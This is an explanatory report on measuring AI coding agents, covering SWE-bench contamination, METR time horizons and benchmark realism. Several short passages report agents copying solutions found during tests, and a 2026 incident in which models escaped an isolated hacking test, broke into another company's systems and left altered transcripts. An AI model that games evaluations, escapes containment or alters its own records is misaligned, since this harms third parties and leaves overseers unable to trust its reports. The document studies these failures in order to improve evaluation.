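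OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too strict. One task asked for a program to read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data it handles. The tests only worked if the agent had created a function called get_annotation, but that name wasn't in the task description. Other tests covered too much. The developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults at once, and the task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

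Contamination gives an agent a bigger advantage when tests are faulty. If a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, an agent that remembers the official fix will pass, even though a good fix written without that memory will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One needed a new Django setting called edit_only, which wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1.

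OpenAI concluded that better scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting them, and urged other developers to do the same. The recited fixes show that the models had memorised some tasks, but not how many, or how much this contributed to their scores. The faulty tests are a stronger reason to distrust small differences near the top, though a difference between 20% and 60% would still mean a good deal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that the audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, an agent that relied only on the report and the code could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

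For about five months, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its models seemed to have memorised much less of it. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that around 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

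### How much contamination raises agents' scores

Several experiments from 2026 try to measure how much agents gain from having seen SWE-bench Verified. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the tasks a model had probably seen and recalculated its score. It counted a task as contaminated if the model could complete unusual pieces of the project's code from memory and the official fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

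For the ten best agents as of October 2025, this left at most 174 of the 500 tasks. Their scores fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. One agent that used Claude Sonnet 4 went from 76.8% to 70.1%. On tasks that take an engineer between one and four hours, the same agent dropped from 33% (14 of 42 tasks) to 24% (6 of 25). With so few tasks, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that agents rely more on memory when the work is hard. All ten agents did worse on the remaining long tasks, but they attempted nearly the same ones, so their results aren't independent.

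The remaining tasks may also be harder for other reasons, since developers later removed or rewrote the official fix for most of them. And a model doesn't necessarily retain a fix that was in its training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that, in very small models, further training on fresh data weakened the effect of a leaked mathematics test. Wu and colleagues also found that the effect of contamination was smaller in newer models. Removing contaminated tasks lowered the success rates of 2023 models by up to 42.5% of their original value, compared with about 5% for the most recent models of 2025.

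In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks they compared more closely. They paired tasks from SWE-bench Verified with other fixed bugs from the same projects, similar in date, length and complexity. They gave two models only the project's name and a description of the bug, and asked which files the fix would change. Across 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 had a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others, compared with 64% and 57% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both differences could be due to chance, and the 95% range for GPT-4.1's difference runs from −3 to 23 points. The other bugs were public too, so the models may have trained on both groups, in which case the comparison would underestimate the effect of exposure.

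Another approach is to disguise the project. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fault, without changing what the software did. Four models did worse on the disguised projects, by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Chen and colleagues tested the changes separately on three of the models. Renaming lowered scores the most, and rewording the reports made little or no difference.

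The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 tasks that arose after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the comparison is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only about five tasks, which a comparison of this size could miss.

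Some of the loss also occurs because the agent can't use its general knowledge of the software as easily, rather than because it had remembered the answer. Anyone who knows Django works faster when its files have their usual names. In one case, an agent took 37 actions to fix an ordinary copy of Django and 217 to make the same change in a disguised copy. That knowledge would be useful to a company that uses Django, but not to one with its own private software.

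These experiments suggest that contamination adds a few percentage points to an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, and perhaps more than ten for some models. Each model kept at least about three quarters of its successes when the project was disguised, so memorised cues can't explain most of them. The distortion may matter less for comparing models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) bases the claim in its title on four sets of short questions. Inflated scores are less of a problem for a company that only wants the better of two agents than for one that needs to know how many migrations will succeed.

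### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access may find the answer while it works, even if the answer was not in its training data. CAISI, which calls this solution contamination, found models looking up walkthroughs for security challenges and newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Yang and colleagues ran 40 searches for 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 35 of the searches, the first ten results included a page about the task, and seven searches led directly to the official solution.

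Finding a solution during a run can inflate scores much more than remembering one from training. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI. An automated judge concluded that 67% of them overstated the agent's ability, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 on average, and the others 0.40. In a sample labelled by hand, the judge missed about a quarter of the copying, so the true share may be higher. Frontier Science was an extreme case, however, and Shao and colleagues found no misleading runs in five of the other sets they examined.

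Agents gained less from leaked answers on medical questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that one agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in an older set. When it found a leaked answer, it was right over 95% of the time. Yet leaks raised overall scores by 4% at most, presumably because the agent would have got many of those questions right anyway.

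It is fair for an agent to search the web during a test, and it should, just as an engineer migrating a database reads other people's scripts. But the test becomes misleading when the agent can look up the answers online and couldn't do so for the customer's tasks.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Evaluators can keep test answers from a model in several ways, but none of them is complete. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that a private test set only stops models from training on the test items. If someone writes a private test of clinical genetics from published case reports, a model can still have read the reports. Private tests may also leak when they are used, because running one on a developer's online service sends the developer the questions. And a developer who repeatedly picks the version of a model that scores best on a test will fit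 the model to that test without training on it.

Tasks that date from after the training cutoff avoid some of these problems, but developers don't always publish the cutoff. When they didn't, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before the model's release. New tasks may also contain old material. BenchChecker sometimes flagged projects as familiar even though they were too new to be in the model's training data, and 90% of these cases were due to code copied from older projects. The supply of new tasks is also limited, and today's new tasks may be in the training data of next year's models.

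Some benchmarks include a marker string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. This only works if developers look for the string and every copy includes it. A forum post that explains how to solve a task probably won't include it. OpenAI recommends password protection for published test sets as well as strict filtering.

Rewording a task prevents a model from recognising its exact words, but the model may still know the solution. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's score on the originals. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators need to change a task's code as well as its description.

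In July OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers write specifically for testing models. Experts already write the tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and trained reviewers grade the results. Commissioned tasks are expensive, and they stop being new once they become public. Experts also tend to draw on problems from their own work, so a new task can still closely resemble thousands that a model was trained on.

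Finally, evaluators can cut off the agent's access to the internet. Epoch AI does this for SWE-bench Verified, and also deletes the part of each project's change history that comes after the report, because it contains the developers' fix. Isolation makes the test less like ordinary work, in which the agent could look things up. It can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test of hacking skills and broke into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. The transcripts contained alterations, so Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the isolation boundary separately instead of relying on the agent's own record. They also caution that one incident, in a test with deliberately relaxed safety settings, doesn't show how often this happens.

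### Problems that nobody had solved

Evaluators can be most confident that a model had no answer to copy when nobody had solved the task before. For example, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. That problem had been open since the late 1970s.

It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. To get either one, you choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of all these products. For the determinant, you add half of them and subtract the other half. A grid with 30 rows has about 2.7 × 10³² products, far too many to calculate one by one. The subtractions make possible a shortcut for the determinant, which takes roughly n³ steps for a grid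 with n rows. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

As with the Navier–Stokes problem, the training data can't have contained the answer, so a leak can't explain the success. (For OpenAI's proof, this assumes that its system hadn't seen Anthropic's.) Both proofs also have versions that the program Lean can check, so a grading error is unlikely. The models had certainly read decades of partial results and related techniques, and developers train them heavily on mathematics. The proofs are therefore excellent evidence that AI can do original mathematics, but they don't show that it can do a kind of work it hasn't practised.

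The historical ciphers that people solved with AI in autumn 2026 are a slightly weaker case. AFP's October report *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Unlike the proof, the letter's text was once known to somebody, so a deciphered copy could in principle have survived in an archive and entered the training data. It is unlikely that this happened for dozens of ciphers that enthusiasts had failed to solve.

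A decipherment can also be checked without a known solution. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but Claude Shannon estimated in the 1940s that a message of around 30 letters is usually enough to leave only one key that produces sensible text. Codes with hundreds of different numbers need much longer messages. The key has to work consistently throughout, because a language model could easily invent a plausible message.

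Neither case gives a success rate. A company that solved two open problems out of 200 could make the same announcements as one that solved two out of two. The ciphers are more informative because Satoshi Tomokiyo keeps an online list of unsolved ones, so the failures are visible too. Tomokiyo told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. That share still isn't the success rate of a single attempt. If 30 people each have a 10% chance of solving a cipher, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them will. The people who cracked the ciphers may also have done part of the work themselves.

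Epoch AI has turned unsolved problems into a regular test, called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Mathematicians contribute problems that people have tried and failed to solve, each with a program that can check proposed solutions. Epoch AI treats each problem as a case study, because an average of the results may not be meaningful. Greg Burnham, who reviews the problems, admits that the requirements are "somewhat unnatural", since few interesting open problems have solutions that a program can check.

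Most work is less exactly specified than proving a theorem, and harder to check. A theorem has an exact statement, and a system can keep trying until a proof checker accepts its proof. Before an agent can migrate a company's database, it may have to work out what an undocumented status code meant to someone who left years ago, and no checker can confirm its guess.

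## Measuring task length in human time

An agent's success on a new five-minute task is weak evidence that it can migrate a database. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, rather than by the number of steps the agent takes. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

### From human timings to a horizon

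METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. About four people typically attempt each task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If three people succeed in 5, 6 and 8 hours, the task counts as 6.2 hours. For 29% of the tasks,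 METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR tries out prompts and software with each model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the resulting agent six times on every task in the main set. Some tasks are private, so METR runs openly released models only through providers that don't store the data. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary.

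Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. If a task takes a person *t* minutes and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the curve is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the α and β that best match the results, and gives each task in a large family less weight so that many similar tasks don't dominate. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

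Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than four hours, which makes it about 48 minutes. The same curve gives the agent a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random selection of task families, tasks and runs from its results, with some appearing more than once, and refits the curve each time. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

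### Common misreadings

The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, but an agent could also run for a week without finishing anything that would take a person an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's observation that people often misinterpreted METR's graph because its measures are complex.

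The person is also new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who has to learn things a regular employee already knows. An engineer who has maintained a company's database for ten years might need only one hour for a repair that METR would count as a four-hour task.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives such an agent the same job every week may therefore find that the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

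A 50% success rate is too low for some work. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that some tasks are only worth automating if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, because failures are damaging and hard to detect. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Kwa estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with flaws in far fewer than 1% of them. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99%.

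### Results from 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person a few seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of just under an hour.

Models improved so quickly that the collection soon had too few tasks that were hard enough for them. In January METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

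The new collection of tasks made the results more precise and also changed them. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed this mainly to the choice of tasks and thought the new ones probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

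| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

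The first five rows are METR's January 2026 estimates, made before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too low. Still, Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the collection contained few very long tasks and many of their human times were guesses.

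METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. An agent with an even chance of completing each of five tasks has a 37.5% chance of scoring at most 20% or at least 80%. Repeating the runs helps less when an agent tends to get the same result on a task each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each run had depended only on the task's length and chance.

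On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that progress has remained exponential on some capabilities, and that models did worse on judgement than on coding. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

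A doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply horizons by about ten each year, compared with a little over three for a doubling time of seven months. At the faster rate, horizons would grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, METR's figure for a month's work, in about a year. The interval around Mythos Preview's horizon alone widens this estimate to between 6 and 15 months. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues and that longer tasks keep getting harder for agents at the same rate.

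### What counts as one long task

A task can take a person a long time because there is a lot to do, because each step depends on the last, or because it involves a hard problem. For example, an engineer might take two days to check 800 unrelated columns for spelling mistakes, to rebuild a chain of stored programs in which each calls the one before, or to find out why one invoice in a million comes out a penny wrong. All three tasks have the same human time, but some might be much harder for an agent than others.

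METR excludes work like the spelling check because it wants each task to be a coherent whole that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times. Searching for particular facts in ten million words isn't a long task either, because many people could each search a portion. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

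If METR counted bundles of short problems as long tasks, horizons would partly measure how rarely an agent makes mistakes on short problems. An agent that solves 99.99% of one-hour problems would have a horizon about ten times as long as one that solves 99.9%, but neither would have shown that it can keep track of a project. A customer could also give each problem to a separate copy of the agent, check the answers and redo the few problems it got wrong.

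This exclusion affects how to interpret other experiments on task length. For example, Wang and colleagues lengthened some HORIZON tasks by combining several into one. By METR's standard, a combined task is longer only if its parts depend on one another.

Most real projects fall somewhere between a bundle and a chain. An engineer might spend two days designing a migration and then eight days moving tables, work that ten people could do in parallel. The whole job takes one person ten days, but ten people could finish it in less than three. METR's Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace at a 50% success rate, which on a strict reading would make this job closer to three days long than ten. METR's rule against trivial splitting removes the clearest bundles but leaves unclear how to count a project like this one.

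### Ord's constant failure rate

The logistic curve is convenient, but METR didn't derive it from a theory of why agents fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple theory in which the agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the task for every minute a person would need. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by *h*, the 50% horizon, so the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). This is the product prediction with minutes of human work in place of stages.

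The theory makes a definite prediction about reliability. An agent reaches 80% on tasks that are log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is 77 minutes, compared with 48 minutes on the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. The two also differ a great deal on long tasks:

| Task length | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
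|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |

One early result was close to Ord's prediction that the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.36. But METR's original paper found that 80% horizons were generally about a fifth as long as 50% ones, and the ratios for later models are further from a third. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that collects METR's results, gives o3 horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, and GPT-5 horizons of 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of 0.07, or 0.09 with the later estimate of 12 hours for the 50% horizon.

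These ratios are evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but the rate could still be constant within each task, because some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 50% on tasks of about three hours and 80% on tasks of about 40 minutes, so the ratio is 0.22 even though Ord's theory holds exactly for each kind of task. GPT-5's results also suggest that tasks vary. If it had a 50% chance on every two-hour task, it would pass all six runs on only one task in 64, but it passed all six on about a third of them.

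The apparent fall in the ratio may be partly due to METR's method. Kwa explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten, which may lower the estimated 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, on 11 of 12 measures, using the same slope for all models predicted results on new tasks better than METR's separate slopes did. With a shared slope, the ratio is the same for every model.

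The choice between the two curves may not matter much for the 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares them on mathematical programming problems and finds that they rank models very similarly and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice matters more at higher reliability. For an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon, Ord's theory gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes, while the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives just over one minute, and METR's data can't show which is right.

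### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's data on 26 models. They used item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of pupils together from right and wrong answers. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could rise at different speeds but never fall.

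The difficulty of the tasks in this collection for AI models rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

To check that their curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their estimates did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some of the new horizons for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the flexible curve nearly coincided. The criticism therefore applies more to estimates of progress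 around the time of GPT-4 than to estimates for 2026.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own improved horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its tasks and labelling it in hours. METR's horizons would still be useful, but a jump from 4 minutes to 15 would mean less than it appears to.

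Kwa had already written in January that a flexible curve would be better. METR hadn't used one because it wanted a method that was easy to understand, had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and needed to repeat the calculation some 300,000 times. In March Alexander Barry tried flexible curves for METR, and they did no better than a straight line with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian, who fitted one curve to all the models, think this was because Barry fitted a separate curve to each.

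The question matters more as METR adds longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same beyond about 30 hours. If two-week tasks were barely harder for agents than two-day ones, a small improvement could multiply the horizon by seven. If they were much harder, the horizon might stall while models continued to improve. A shorter doubling time on a new set of tasks could therefore reflect the tasks as well as progress in the models.

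### Doubts about the human timings

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact, though it may come from a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation but included the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

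Much of the uncertainty comes from people who fail. Suppose a fourth person tries the task that the other three finished in 5, 6 and 8 hours, but gives up after 10. METR would still count the task as 6.2 hours long, although the fourth person would have needed more than 10. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Kwa had acknowledged that counting failures would increase the estimated task lengths, and explained that METR left failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

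The horizons would probably be shorter if METR timed engineers at leading AI companies or people who already knew the project, because they would finish faster than its contractors. But using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the human times by about 25%. Kwa thinks METR's choices are reasonable and that consistency matters most.

These changes have little effect on the doubling time because it depends on the ratio between horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles and the ratios stay the same. The tasks also range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold or threefold error at one end has a limited effect. An error that grew with task length would still change the doubling time somewhat. Growth from 4 minutes to 8 hours is 6.9 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and the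 true endpoint were 4 hours, there would be 5.9 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time would be 17% longer.

Such an error is possible because METR had timed people on so few of the long tasks. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that METR could therefore misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and lead METR to underestimate the growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the published data and has asked METR for the missing information.

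### A common unit for different kinds of difficulty

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR as hoping for an "omnibenchmark" that would compare almost any model on almost any task in units of human time. A more basic objection is that no single unit can do this, because tasks are hard in different ways. An engineer may need two days to retype 3,000 column definitions that an agent can convert in a minute. The same engineer could find out what a status code means with a five-minute phone call, which an agent without a phone can't make. Adding tasks like the retyping to a test would lengthen the agent's measured horizon, and adding tasks like the phone call would shorten it.

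Some evidence supports the objection even within software. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why. Outside software, horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and Kwa writes that time horizon doesn't suit every set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis shows how to check whether it suits a particular set. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If it predicted difficulty poorly, a model's horizon could grow tenfold with hardly any change in what the model can do.

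A company can therefore rely on METR's horizons more for comparing agents than for predicting how they will do on a particular migration. Agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparing them is somewhat less uncertain than their separate intervals imply. Kwa still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. To predict its own results, the company would have to time its engineers on a range of past migrations and then run the agent on copies of them. It would need enough long migrations to avoid the problem METR had in May, when only five tasks were as long as the horizon it was trying to measure.

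## Realistic tasks and actual work

A company that tests an agent on copies of its past migrations leaves out part of the job. During the original migrations, the sales department kept adding customers, nobody remembered what one of the status codes meant, and a serious error would have stopped the invoices from going out. In a copy, the records don't change, someone has documented the codes, and the evaluators can restore the database if the agent ruins it.

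People can argue endlessly about whether a test is "realistic", but evaluators can check it for particular features of real work:

| Feature | What to ask about the test | Example from a migration |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Does the agent have to work out what would count as finished? | The request is "move us to PostgreSQL", with no list of what must keep working |
| Missing context | Do the instructions and files lack something the agent needs? | Only the finance department knows why some invoices are negative |
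| Other people | Does the result depend on what others do or agree to? | Two departments want the system offline on different days |
| Changing surroundings | Does anything change that the agent didn't change itself? | Staff keep entering orders during the move |
| Costly mistakes | Can the agent do damage that nobody can undo? | It deletes the old tables before anyone has tested the backup |
| Slow feedback | Does it take a long time to find out whether a decision was right? | A badly designed table causes no trouble until the year-end accounts |
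| Quality beyond the tests | Could the work pass every automatic check and still be unacceptable to an expert? | The new code works, but nobody else can maintain it |

These features don't always make work harder. An agent that can ask the finance department about the negative invoices may do better than one that has to guess on an isolated machine.

### Why benchmarks leave these features out

Most of the features make a test harder to run or score. An automatic grader can't check whether an agent has met an unstated goal, so benchmark designers state the goal exactly. They want every agent to face the same task, which rules out a customer who changes their mind halfway through. They reset the machine after each trial, so mistakes have no lasting effect. They also need results within hours or days. METR makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to both people and agents, although most real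 work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

Quality control can also make a benchmark less realistic. SWE-bench Verified leaves out tasks with vague bug reports, which makes its scores easier to trust, but developers often receive such reports, and part of their job is to find out what the reports mean.

Ramez Naam (2026) describes a selection bias in benchmarks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If a machine has to judge success, benchmarks will favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones, even within computer science.

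### Success on messier tasks

METR tried to measure the effect of messiness in its original time-horizon paper. It rated the longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no features of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change, whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake, and whether it has to go looking for information. Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, and each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

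The figure comes from comparing existing tasks, so the messier ones may also have been harder in ways METR didn't rate. The tasks weren't very messy overall. They had 3.2 of the 16 features on average and none had more than 8, whereas METR thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The 8-point rule can't be extended that far, since it would mean six more features cut an agent's success rate from 50% to almost zero.

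Agents scored lower on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones, but METR also found that their success rate had risen at a similar speed on both kinds of task, at least within this limited range.

### Automatic tests and expert judgement

Automated software tests usually check what the code does, but a project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with documentation and tests. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

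That statement is based on METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the project maintainers' own tests, but none were ready to merge into the projects' official code. The researchers estimated that even the attempts that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. An agent could therefore save a developer considerable time and still score zero if its work had to be ready to merge. The study was small and covered only one model, which is now very old.

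METR published a follow-up in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, if the maintainers accepted 51% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 75% (0.51/0.68). Even after this adjustment, scores from maintainers were about 24 percentage points lower than scores from the automatic tests.

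This is better evidence about grading than a comparison of two benchmarks, because the tests and the maintainers judged the same changes. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. An agent could do the same, and some of the rejected changes might have been accepted after one round of comments.

*FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had passed 80% about a year earlier, but the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the gap doesn't show how much harder it is to satisfy a maintainer than to pass tests. Grading by maintainers'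 decisions captures quality beyond the tests but not slow feedback, because a maintainer has to decide before anyone knows whether a change will cause trouble six months later.

### Paid freelance projects

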